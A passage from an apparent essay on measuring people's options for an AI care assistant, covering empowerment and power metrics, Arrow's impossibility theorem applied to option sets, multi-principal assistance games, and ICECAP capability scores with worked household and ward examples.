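| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is clear for such a small study, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to empowerment, because people may simply like an assistant that interrupts less often and more briefly. Sixty-one percent of participants found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Ellis and colleagues also didn't test whether people could write a wider variety of programs with its help, which is what widening their options would mean here.

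### Counting goals by how reliably a person attains them

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, as the crossed wires showed. Their power metric starts from a list of possible goals, each defined as a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. For each goal g, the assistant estimates how well Ada would do if she tried to attain it:

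C(g) = 1 if the goal is attained now; otherwise C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) at the next step

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A goal that Ada is sure to attain in t steps has C = γᵗ, and one that she can never attain has C = 0. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six axioms. Under these axioms, C depends only on the probabilities of what happens and equals 1 only for goals already attained. Many formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic.

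A second formula combines the goals into a single number of bits:

I = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals g

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the metric favours reliable goals. Seven axioms lead to this formula. Under the first, neutrality, only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are. This axiom plays the same role as the first axiom of the counting theorem, and Sen's objection to that axiom applies here too. The next three require that making any goal easier to attain raises Ada's power, that goals equally attainable in two situations don't affect how the situations compare, and that adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing. Together, these four axioms imply that the metric must transform each C, add the results and then transform the total.

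Under the fifth axiom, Ada counts as more powerful when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This rules out transformations that count two half-chances as equal to one certainty. The sixth requires that delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher, which narrows the first transformation to C^ζ, with ζ above 1. The seventh requires power to add up across independent parts of life, which makes the second transformation a logarithm.

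Ada's crossed wires illustrate the effect of ζ. If we treat each of the four results as a goal and ignore the discount, C is 1/2 for each. With ζ = 1, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit, the same as if she had two goals she could achieve with certainty. With ζ = 2, each goal adds only 1/4, so the sum is 1 and her power is zero.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because of a symmetry. If Ada can choose any of k outcomes for sure, her power is log₂ k, and if the outcome is uniformly random whatever she does, her power is −log₂ k. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people value reliability, and the choice of ζ can change decisions. For example, eight goals that Ada can each attain 60 percent of the time count as 2.88 certain goals with ζ = 2 but only 1.73 with ζ = 3, so they rank above two certain goals in the first case and below them in the second.

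The metric is mathematically close to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single decision by a perfectly rational person, with each outcome as a goal and ζ = 1, power is at least as large as the channel capacity. For larger ζ, it is at least as large as the capacity with a penalty for leftover uncertainty:

I ≥ the maximum of [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A) ]

The left side is Ada's power, and I(A; S) on the right is the mutual information. For the crossed wires with ζ = 2, the right side is 1 − 1 = 0, which equals her power. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce power but not channel capacity.

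### Where the measures part from counting

The table gives three measures for Ada's controller, with ζ = 2 and no discount. The lamp, radio, blinds and heater are the only goals. Heitzig and Potham normally require the list of goals to also cover the present state, which prevents negative scores, but they drop this when comparing power with channel capacity.

| Controller | Possible results | Empowerment | Power metric |
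|---|---|---|---|
| Every button does its own job | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each button does its own job or the next one's | 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Every button gives a random result | 4 | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Every button turns on the lamp | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Buttons work, but Ada hits the next one half the time | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

When outcomes are certain and nobody makes mistakes, both measures in bits equal the logarithm of the count. With noise, they can differ from that logarithm and from each other. The last row matters most on a ward, where many patients have shaky hands or poor eyesight. Channel capacity describes the controller, so it doesn't reflect Ada's mistakes. Effective empowerment doesn't reflect them either, because it depends on the button she pressed rather than the one she meant to press.

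The power metric also distinguishes the fasting woman from the starving one, because it depends on what each would achieve if she tried to eat, whether or not she tries.

Empowerment also treats delay differently from the other measure. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the other measure falls by 0.3 bits if Ada has to wait one more step for everything. Her empowerment stays the same if the results still arrive before the end of the n steps, but falls to zero if they arrive later.

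### Longer menus and extra questions

Extra options can lower a person's power by making mistakes more likely. Suppose Ada is nine times as likely to pick the item she wants from a menu as any particular wrong item. With two items, she gets the right one 90 percent of the time, and her power is 0.70 bits. With eight, she gets it only 56 percent of the time, but she has more goals to choose from, so her power rises to 1.34 bits. With 64, she gets it 12.5 percent of the time, and her power falls to zero. Heitzig and Potham show that the menu size that gives her the most power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how consistently she picks what she wants. In this example e^β is 9 and ζ is 2, so the best menu has eight items, whereas an assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items indefinitely.

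The formula can wrongly favor removing options. If the assistant wrongly believes that Ada is only three times as likely to pick the right item, the best menu has two items. The assistant would then take six options away from her and score this as an increase in her power. Under a count or set inclusion, removing options never scores as an increase.

Asking for confirmation can also increase power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives or confirms the wrong command 10 percent of the time, with γ = 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, the discounted chance of the intended result is 0.89. Asking once before acting raises it to 0.96, but asking twice lowers it slightly because it adds delay and another chance for error. The assistant does eventually obey, since a goal that stays out of reach adds nothing to C. Unlike the hovering copilot, it therefore has a reason not to keep every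 option open indefinitely.

### Splitting one outcome into several

All these numbers depend on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose Ada can reach either the bathroom or the balcony for sure, which gives her 1 bit. If the designer lists each of the balcony's two chairs as a separate goal, she has three goals and 1.58 bits, although nothing in her life has changed. If her second goal is instead watching television, and the designer replaces it with 63 separate channels, she goes from 1 bit to 6. With several people, relisting goals this way can also change who appears to have the least empowerment.

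Splitting a goal can also lower the power metric when chance decides between the parts. Suppose the balcony is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and "balcony in the sun" and "balcony in the rain" count as two goals. Ada has a half chance of each, so with ζ = 2 they count together as half a goal, and her power drops from 1 bit to 0.58. Her empowerment stays at 1 bit because the visitor can't learn anything from the weather about what she did.

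Klyubin and colleagues met the problem at the start, when they asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The page ends up the same, but the reader feels a difference. They chose to count whatever the agent perceives, so better senses can raise empowerment without any new abilities. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent that can push a box around a grid has more empowerment near the box once it can also sense where the box is. A similar problem arises with the coding assistant, because renaming a variable changes the later text and so counts as influence, even if the program does the same thing.

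Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. To address this, they suggest treating every state in the assistant's model of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. Somebody still has to decide how finely the model divides the world. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had themselves argued against using single states as goals, partly because the resulting list works poorly when the model becomes more detailed.

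### What the designer has to fix

Each method needs decisions about outcomes, time and behaviour before it can give Ada a number.

| | What counts as a different outcome | How far ahead | Whose behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | Whatever the agent can perceive | n steps | The most informative possible |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | The craft's final position | The length of a simulated flight | Random |
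| Myers and colleagues | The state of the environment | No fixed limit, but later counts less | The person's own |
| Ellis and colleagues | The later text of the program | The effect of the next word or symbol | A language model's prediction |
| Heitzig and Potham | The goals on a list | No fixed limit, but later counts less | What the person would do for each goal, mistakes included |

The horizon, or how many steps ahead the agent looks, matters as much as the list of outcomes. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that looks only one step ahead scores the same in a locked room as in an open field, unless a wall is right beside it. If it looks far enough ahead to reach every square from every other, it scores the same everywhere.

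An hour of physiotherapy takes up Ada's afternoon but may let her climb the stairs again in a month. An assistant that looked only one day ahead would count just the lost afternoon. On Heitzig and Potham's metric, with daily steps and ζ = 2, being sure of climbing the stairs in 30 days counts as 0.55 of a goal today if γ is 0.99, but only 0.002 if γ is 0.9. The choice of γ therefore largely determines whether the assistant will suggest physiotherapy.

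## What can be combined when nothing is compared between people

Once the designer has made these choices, each person has a ranking of the option sets that different plans would leave them with. An assistant can make some decisions from these separate rankings alone. It can approve any plan that shrinks nobody's option set and widens at least one person's. Economists apply the same test to preferences and call it the Pareto principle.

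In the household, plans A, B and C all pass when compared with doing nothing, as long as each only adds goals for the person it helps. But none of the three passes when compared with another. For example, switching from plan A to plan B would give Ben 48 more goals but take 2 away from Ada. The assistant can therefore conclude that it should do something, but not which plan to choose.

Set inclusion leaves most pairs of option sets unranked even for one person, and far fewer pairs can be ranked when more people are added. If three people each have ten possible options and we pick two plans at random, the chance that one plan gives every person all the options the other gives them is about 1 in 3,000. Real plans are less random, since many help one person without affecting the rest, but an assistant often has to choose between competing uses of the same hour.

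The test settles more cases if we replace set inclusion with an index measured in bits, so that a plan passes if it raises someone's index and lowers nobody's. Moving Ada's bed downstairs could then pass even though she would lose the balcony, because gaining the kitchen and the garden would offset that loss. This trades some of Ada's options for others, but it still doesn't weigh her against Ben.

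### Whoever gets help first keeps it

Suppose the assistant carries out plan A and reconsiders a month later. Ada now has 4 goals, so switching to plan B would shrink her option set and fail the test. If the assistant had started with plan B, switching to plan A would fail because Ben would lose 48 goals. Whichever plan the assistant carries out first therefore stays in place, only because it came first.

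The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose the assistant already carries Ada's meals upstairs every day. If doing nothing means continuing this, the assistant can never stop, because stopping would leave her worse off. If it means switching the assistant off, carrying her meals counts as a benefit, and the assistant could just as well help Ben in some other way instead. Forecasts cause a similar problem. If Ada's hip is healing and she would have 8 goals by spring without any help, a plan that leaves her with 6 gives her more options than she has today but fewer than she would have had anyway.

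The test also protects unfair starting points. If Ben has the only key to the kitchen, giving Ada a copy takes away his option of keeping her out. His new set of options no longer includes all his old ones, so the plan fails the test, however much Ada gains.

### Arrow's theorem with plans and option sets

To choose among A, B and C, the assistant needs a rule that also works when one person gains and another loses. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any such rule could be built from people's rankings alone. He had preferences in mind, but we can let each person rank the plans by the option sets they would have under them. His conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists them, then become:

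1. Unrestricted domain. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering. The result is a transitive ranking of all the plans, with ties allowed.
3. Weak Pareto. If everyone has a better option set under one plan than under another, that plan ranks higher.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. How two plans rank depends on people's rankings of those two plans, and not on how they rank any third plan.
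5. No dictator. Nobody's ranking always prevails, whatever the others' rankings are.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three plans and at least two people. Majority voting, for example, fails the second condition. Suppose that three new plans would leave the household with these numbers of goals:

| | Plan D | Plan E | Plan F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 4 | 2 |
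| Ben | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| Cleo | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Ada and Cleo have more goals under D than under E, Ada and Ben have more under E than under F, and Ben and Cleo have more under F than under D. Whichever plan the assistant picks, two of the three people would have more options under another.

The usual proof, which Le Breton and Weymark (2002) outline in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, starts by showing that a person who can overrule the others on one pair of plans can do so on every pair. Suppose the rule ranks D above E whenever Ada does and the other two disagree. Suppose also that Ada ranks D first, E second and F third, while Ben and Cleo both put E at the top. Ada prevails on D and E, and everyone ranks E above F, so the rule must rank D above E, E above F, and therefore D above F. This holds however Ben and Cleo rank D and F, so Ada prevails on that pair too. Similar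 steps show that she prevails on every other pair.

Power also concentrates in fewer and fewer people. Suppose Ada and Ben prevail over Cleo whenever they agree. In the table, both do better under E than under F, so E ranks above F. Only Ada does better under D than under F, so if the rule ranks D above F, she has prevailed alone. If it doesn't, F ranks at least as high as D, so E ranks above D, and Ben has prevailed alone because only he does better under E than under D. Either way, one person has prevailed alone on one pair of options and will therefore prevail on every pair. By the third condition, the whole household prevails when it is unanimous, so repeating the argument shrinks the group that prevails until it is a single dictator.

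### Which condition to give up

The third condition looks the safest, although Sen showed that it can conflict with letting each person decide their own private matters. The fourth is easier to doubt, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have said surprisingly little to justify it. Some familiar rules violate it, including the Borda count, which gives each plan points for its position in each person's ranking, such as 4 for first place and 1 for last out of four. If one person ranks four plans W, X, Y, Z and two people rank them X, W, Y, Z, then X beats W by 11 points to 10. If the first person moves X from second place to last, W wins by 10 points to 9, even though no one has changed their order of W and X. The economist Marc Fleurbaey also relaxes this condition to get around Arrow's theorem, but more selectively.

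Giving up part of the second condition leads back to the test that nobody may lose. Suppose the assistant treats any two plans as tied when this test can't rank them. Plan A then ties with plan B, and so does a shortened version of plan A that leaves Ada with 3 goals instead of 4. But plan A beats its shortened version, so the ties are not transitive. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a rule allows non-transitive ties and meets Arrow's other conditions, there must be a group whose members prevail when they agree and can each veto any ranking they oppose. Under the no-one-loses test, this group is the whole household. A smaller group would settle more cases, but the rule would ignore everyone outside the group whenever its members agreed.

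### Ada and Ben alone

The problem is easier to see with two people. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) give a proof that needs only one set of rankings instead of every possible combination. They replace independence with neutrality, which means that the rule uses only each person's own ordering and must treat two pairs of plans alike if Ada and Ben rank both pairs in the same pattern.

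Suppose the assistant ranks plan A above plan B, though A is better for Ada and worse for Ben. Now take any other two plans, one of which is better for Ada. If that plan is worse for Ben, the assistant must rank it higher because the pattern of gain and loss is the same as before. If it is no worse for Ben, the assistant must rank it higher because it passes the no-one-loses test. So the assistant always favors the plan that is better for Ada, whatever its effect on Ben.

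Calling A and B a tie leads to a contradiction. Plan A beats its shortened version, because it gives Ada more goals and Ben no fewer. If B ties with A, then B must also beat the shortened version. But in that comparison Ben gains and Ada loses, so by the same argument Ben always prevails, and B must beat A.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against neutrality with an example in which two people who both love chocolate are to share a box of 100. Many of us would say that if one person has all the chocolates, it would be better to give one chocolate to the other person. But neutrality then implies that it is better to hand over a second chocolate, and a third, until the other person has the whole box. Samuelson called the condition "monstrously 'unreasonable'". Feldman and Serrano reply that society needn't accept the first transfer, and that majority voting and other widely used procedures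 are neutral too.

Samuelson's objection seems stronger for an assistant that works with options. A neutral rule can't distinguish between taking a goal from Ben when he has 16 and Ada has 2, and taking it from him when he has 2 and she has 16, because Ada gains and Ben loses in both cases. But the assistant knows what is in each option set, so it can see that Ben would lose a television channel in the first case and the bathroom in the second. To use this knowledge to decide for Ada in the first case and for Ben in the second, it would have to judge that one person's gain matters more than the other's loss, which is a comparison of units.

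### Why numbers for each person don't help

Arrow's rule takes only rankings as input, but an assistant could also use numbers, such as how many bits each person would have. In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework to include numbers of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that they avoid the impossibility only if they are comparable between people.

If Ada's scale can't be compared with Ben's, we can stretch and shift hers, as with Ben's numbers for tea and coffee, and the assistant's decision must stay the same. This lets us change her numbers for any two plans to any values we like, as long as the higher one stays higher. We can do the same with Ben's. So a rule that looks at two plans at a time can use only which plan is better for each person, and Arrow's proof applies again.

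This argument needs the independence condition. A rule that can also refer to a third situation, such as doing nothing, can use more of the numbers. The product rule does this by multiplying everyone's gains from a starting point, so it needs no common unit.

Ada's and Ben's scales use the same unit, because a bit is defined the same way for everyone. But a designer who chooses a rule that trades one of Ada's bits for one of Ben's is also choosing to value the two equally.

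Shared grades would also be enough, even without numbers. Suppose the ward staff grade each patient's options under each plan as good, fair or poor, and the assistant ranks the plans by their median grade. With an odd number of patients, three or more, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method from this idea, insist that everyone must use the grades in a common language. If different people could have very different standards for "good", the grades would carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's would apply. Common grades therefore allow the assistant to combine people's options only because someone has already compared levels between people.

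### Rankings in which more is always better

Arrow's first condition doesn't fit options very well. If an extra option never makes a set worse, nobody can rank a set of options below a smaller set it contains, so many combinations of rankings will never occur. Arrow accepted that if each person cares only about their own consumption, a rule needn't handle cases in which someone wants less. So we have to ask whether his impossibility result still holds when only some rankings are possible.

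The theorem doesn't always hold. Suppose the plans differ only in when the assistant serves dinner. Each person has the most options for the evening if dinner is at a certain time, and fewer the further dinner is from that time. With an odd number of people, majority voting then produces a proper ranking, with the middle person's best time at the top. But Le Breton and Weymark find in their survey that, apart from one-dimensional cases like this, some version of the theorem typically holds for the rankings that economists consider realistic.

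One of their examples, in which people rank events by how likely they are, is very close to ranking option sets. An event is a set of possible states of the world. Each person gives every state a weight and ranks the set with the larger total higher, so adding a state never lowers a set's rank. The mathematics is the same if we replace states with dishes, and events with menus for a family that eats together. Suppose there are at least four dishes, each person weighs them differently, and the rule meets Arrow's conditions of weak Pareto and independence. Then one person's ranking prevails for almost every pair of menus. The only possible exception is when that person prefers a single dish to a menu of all the others.

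Everyone in this example shares the same menu, but in the household each person has their own option set, so we also need results for people who rank plans only by what they themselves get. Suppose we describe each person's options along two dimensions, such as mobility and company, and everyone prefers more of both, though they can disagree about how much company makes up for a loss of mobility. Le Breton and Weymark report that under the usual assumptions about such rankings, a rule that meets weak Pareto and independence again has a dictator, as long as everyone always has at least some mobility or company.

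If a plan can leave someone with nothing at all, a rule can technically avoid making anyone a dictator. The economist Kim Border constructed such a rule for two people. Applied to Ada and Ben, it lets Ben decide between any two plans that leave both of them with something. Any such plan ranks above one that leaves only Ada with something, which ranks above one that leaves only Ben with something. Ben isn't a dictator, because he doesn't prevail in that last comparison, but the rule would be of little help to a household.

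These results assume that any combination of individual option sets is possible, but an assistant with one free hour can't widen everyone's options. Le Breton and Weymark know of no general result for such cases, but they describe one case that resembles a ward. Suppose a robot has as many visiting times as there are patients, and gives each patient one of them. Patients care only about their own time and may rank the times in any order. With four or more patients, no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.

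Ranking larger sets higher therefore offers little protection as long as people can still disagree about sets that don't contain one another. In *Welfarist-consequentialism, similarity of attitudes, and Arrow’s general impossibility theorem*, Suzumura and Xu (2004) developed two frameworks for people who care about both what they get and the options they chose it from, and found that each allows some ways around Arrow's theorem. *Consequences, opportunities, and Arrovian impossibility theorems with consequentialist domains* (2009) studies people who put outcomes before opportunities. Both papers concern preferences about options, which an assistant would still have to learn, rather than option sets measured from outside.

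### One index for everyone

A designer could remove the disagreement by measuring everyone's options with the same index, but a shared index isn't enough if the rule has to work for any index. Le Breton and Weymark report a theorem by James Redekop in which everyone ranks their own goods in the same way. The impossibility remains as long as that common ranking could be any of a fairly wide range, because people still receive different goods.

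Heitzig and Potham's power metric goes further, because the designer settles the list of goals and the parameters in advance. A model of the household then gives only one number for each person under each plan, and so only one combination of rankings, which economists call a single profile. The usual proof of Arrow's theorem no longer works, because it relies on changing people's rankings of some plans while keeping others fixed. Independence no longer constrains a rule either, because it requires consistent answers across different profiles and there is only one.

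Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, points out that rules can meet weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship together if even one person's ranking is known in advance. Nguyen also proves limits on what these rules can do.

The escape rests on two assumptions. One is that applying the same index to everyone is acceptable. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) starts from a similar problem in Rawls's theory, which compares people by their shares of "primary goods" such as rights and income. Arrow objected that weighing these goods against one another is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". The philosopher Richard Arneson turned this into a dilemma. If everyone's goods get the same weights, people with unusual preferences can complain that their lives are judged by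 someone else's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's preferences, the index seems to become a measure of welfare again. An assistant might hear this complaint from Ada if she would happily give up ten television channels for the balcony, but the index counts the balcony and each channel as one goal apiece.

Making the index respect preferences also brings back a form of Arrow's problem. Fleurbaey considers three requirements for an index that ranks people's situations, where a situation consists of what a person has and how they value it. The index must agree with each person's preferences about their own situation, depend only on the utility they get there and not on what they would get elsewhere, and use only the order of their preferences. Under the first two requirements, whoever has the higher utility number must rank as better off. But if Ada's number is higher than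 Ben's, we can change the numbers so that Ben's is higher while keeping each person's preferences in the same order, and under the third requirement the ranking must then stay the same. No index can meet all three requirements. Fleurbaey's solution drops the second.

The other assumption is that the assistant's rule isn't neutral. Feldman and Serrano's proof for Ada and Ben uses a single profile, so it still applies when the index is fixed. A single profile can be harmless in larger groups, and they give an example with three people and four alternatives in which majority voting works. But they also prove an impossibility for larger groups under stronger versions of neutrality and of diversity in people's rankings. To be sure of avoiding a dictator, an assistant with a fixed index therefore needs to consider more than who gains and who loses. It could consider how many bits each person has,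 as the sum rule and maximin do, but then it is comparing people.

### Assistants that learn several people's preferences

An assistant that learns what people want faces all these difficulties, and people may also mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem by extending the assistance game to a robot that works for several people. The robot watches each person act, infers what they value, and tries to maximise a combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum. A person who is the only one the robot works for wants it to learn their true preferences, but when it works for several people, each wants to pull its decision towards their own preferences.

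A theorem that Gibbard published in 1973 limits what a designer can do about this. It applies here when the robot's procedure leaves nothing to chance and its later actions matter much more to people than their own demonstrations. Each person then has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do only if the procedure restricts the robot to two possible courses of action or lets one person choose. Otherwise, someone's best demonstration can depend on what the others show the robot.

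Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid whose squares differed in three features. One simulated person, who liked the first two features, showed the robot a route. That person did best by showing the route they really wanted when the other person liked only the first feature, but by showing a different route when the other person liked only the third. At home, Ben might respond to Ada's love of quiet evenings by acting as though he can't bear an evening without music.

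People have less reason to pretend if they lose something by pretending. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in a follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They call a procedure collegial if people obtain enough of their rewards through their own actions. For example, if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, honesty is always the best strategy once people care more than ten times as much about the direct results of their demonstrations as about what the robot does afterwards. Weaker incentives also help. In a vote with three people and three alternatives, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the direct results count as much as the outcome of the vote.

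The condition is a poor fit for a ward. Patients who can do little for themselves get most of their rewards from the robot, so they have the least to lose by exaggerating. Honest demonstrations wouldn't remove the need to compare people, because the robot in both papers maximises a sum of rewards. In one of the settings, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues put everyone on a common scale by assuming that each person's rewards add up to 1.

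The assistant that Heitzig and Potham later proposed doesn't try to learn people's preferences, so nobody could mislead it about them. But it still has to learn what people can do, partly from their behaviour. If it gives priority to people with few options, Ben could get more of its time by never taking the stairs while it is watching.

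## Putting different people's capabilities on one scale

Health economists find out what people can do by asking them instead of watching them. They use short questionnaires and turn the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Everyone's score is on the same scale, so any two people can be compared.

### From five answers to a score

The best-known capability questionnaires belong to the ICECAP family, which health economists in Britain developed from Sen's approach. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* lists versions for adults in general, for people aged 65 and over, for people near the end of life and for those close to them. The Dutch health care institute recommends using ICECAP alongside a health questionnaire to evaluate long-term care.

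The general version, ICECAP-A, covers five attributes: stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (achieving and progressing) and enjoyment. For each attribute, people choose one of four levels, from 4 for full capability to 1 for none. The five answers form one of 1,024 possible codes, such as 21231.

Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) interviewed 413 adults in Britain to turn these codes into numbers, in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*. Each person looked at 16 imaginary lives, each described by one level of every attribute, and picked the best and worst thing about each. If people often chose full attachment over full autonomy as the best thing about a life, full attachment got a larger weight. Flynn and colleagues then shifted and stretched the weights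 so that the lowest levels add up to 0 and the highest to 1.

| | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

A person's score is the sum of five weights. If Ada's code is 21231, she scores 0.1013 − 0.0239 + 0.0836 + 0.1588 − 0.0026 = 0.3172. If help from an assistant moves her to 43342, she scores 0.8175.

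These scores allow comparisons of both levels and units between people. Taking Ada from no autonomy to a little adds 0.077, while taking Ben from a lot of autonomy to full autonomy adds 0.032, so an assistant that maximised the total would help Ada. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people would value improvements more for those with very low capability. But the researchers asked interviewees to compare good and bad things within one imaginary life, not to weigh one person's gain against another's. The comparison between people comes from the researchers' decision to give everyone the same weights and end points.

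ICECAP could have put zero at death, as many health measures do. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, tried this with ICECAP-O, the version for older people. Only 26 percent of respondents clearly fitted the assumptions of the statistical model, and at least 14 percent clearly did not. The model cannot handle people who refuse to call any life worse than death, and the worst lives came out as better or worse than death depending on how many such people the researchers assumed there were. ICECAP's developers kept zero at no capability, partly because they wanted to identify people in great need rather than trade years of life against quality.

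### Whose priorities the weights reflect

The single set of published weights is an average across two groups that Flynn and colleagues found among their respondents. The 216 people in one group cared most about attachment, while the 197 in the other cared most about stability, with autonomy a close second.

Suppose one life has full attachment and no autonomy, another has full autonomy and no attachment, and the two are otherwise equal. According to each group's estimates, the attachment group prefers the life with attachment and the stability group prefers the life with autonomy. The published weights give 0.234 to the life with attachment and 0.164 to the life with autonomy, so the combined ranking goes against the preference of the stability group, which is nearly half the sample.

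Lonelier respondents tended to put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. People who care less about company may end up with less of it, or lonely people may learn to stop minding. Flynn and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. If lonely people have adapted, there is a case for overruling their preferences. If they simply prefer independence, an assistant using the average weights could keep sending them visitors they don't want.

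Priorities may also differ between countries, and Flynn and colleagues advise estimating new weights for each one. But *Purpose in life as a predictor of capability well-being among older adults* uses British weights to study people in Thailand. According to *Quality of life in older adults following a hip fracture*, those weights came from 255 older people.

### Options or achievements

A capability questionnaire should distinguish a woman who is fasting from one who is starving. ICECAP-A's wording is meant to do this. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that people choose among statements that begin with phrases like "I am able to" and "I can have".

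Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, asked 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis what they were able to do and what they actually did on each attribute. The two answers were the same 86 percent of the time. Capability was higher in 12 percent of cases. Functioning was higher in the other 2 percent, which makes little sense because people can't do more than they are able to do. About a third of people reported more capability than functioning on at least one attribute, most often achievement.

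People may use most of their options, at least when there are only four broad levels to choose from, or they may describe the life they have when asked about the life they could have. Al-Janabi's questionnaire put both questions side by side, which probably made the difference easier to notice than on the ordinary form. Choosing whether to measure capability or functioning could affect who gets help, because reported capability varied more with education and reported functioning varied more with health.

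ICECAP also measures each attribute separately, whereas a capability in Sen's sense is a set of combinations. Suppose Ada could either live alone and be independent or move in with her sister and have company. She might reasonably rate herself highly on both autonomy and attachment, and her score would then match that of someone who could have both at once.

### People who find the questions hard

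Capability scores seem to reflect large differences among frail people. In *Validation of the Spanish Version of the ICECAP-O for Nursing Home Residents*, residents with dementia scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.63 found in Dutch and German homes. Older people living in the community averaged between 0.81 and 0.84. The Spanish scores were also strongly related to physical health. Illness could produce this relationship by removing options, but it would also appear if people were mainly reporting how they felt.

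*Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014) reports that when people answered the same capability questions two weeks apart, their answers were moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than answers about health.

Dementia makes capability questionnaires harder to answer. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer’s disease*, asked 23 people with mild or moderate dementia to think aloud as they filled in two questionnaires about capability and two about health. Error rates were 13.7 to 18.3 percent on the capability questionnaires and 5.1 to 8.4 percent on the health ones. About half of all errors came from trouble with comprehension, often of abstract ideas such as dignity, and only 5 percent came from trouble with memory. Participants also confused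 what they could do with what they did. Kinchin and colleagues suggest that questions tied to concrete experiences might work better. On a ward, for example, a nurse could ask whether a patient could get to the garden today if she wanted to.

Someone else usually answers for people with more severe dementia. In Makai, Beckebans and colleagues' (2014) *Quality of Life of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, nursing staff filled in ICECAP-O for 95 residents of a German home. Staff in English care homes did the same in *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life*, which covered 748 residents and was open to people who lacked the capacity to consent.

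*Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life* describes another questionnaire, ASCOT-Proxy, on which staff answer each question twice, once as they think the resident would and once from their own point of view. An assistant that relied on either answer would learn what the staff believe about a resident's options. If nobody has offered a resident a walking frame, the staff may not know that she could use one.

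### Counting what people lack

In 2011, Sabina Alkire and James Foster, the economist who devised the index of effective freedom, published a method for measuring poverty in several dimensions. Researchers choose the dimensions, assign them weights that add up to 1, and set a cut-off in each. Anyone below a cut-off counts as deprived in that dimension, and a person's deprivation score is the total weight of the dimensions in which they are deprived. A person counts as poor if this score reaches a second cut-off.

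We can apply the method to the ICECAP codes, with equal weights and level 3 as the cut-off for every attribute. Ada, at 21231, is deprived in everything except achievement, so her score is 4/5. At 43342, she would be deprived only in enjoyment, and her score would be 1/5. If the second cut-off is 2/5, she counts as poor at 21231 but not at 43342.

For a whole ward, the simplest version multiplies the share of patients who are poor by their average deprivation score. If three of ten patients are poor, with scores of 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, the result is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

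Unlike an ICECAP score, this measure doesn't let a surplus in one dimension, such as attachment, make up for a shortage in another, such as autonomy. But this simple version ignores every change that doesn't cross a cut-off. If Ada's autonomy falls from level 2 to level 1, her score stays at 4/5, and an assistant that tried to reduce the ward's total would have no reason to prevent the loss. It might prefer to help someone just below a cut-off, since a small improvement would take them over it. Other versions of the method measure how far below each cut-off a person is, but they need finer measurements than a choice among a few statements.

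Setting cut-offs also involves comparing people. A designer who gives Ada and Ben the same cut-off for mobility has decided that they need the same amount of it. If the designer also gives everyone the same weights, the method can't reflect that Ada cares more about mobility and Cleo cares more about peace and quiet.

### More of everything, and still a contradiction

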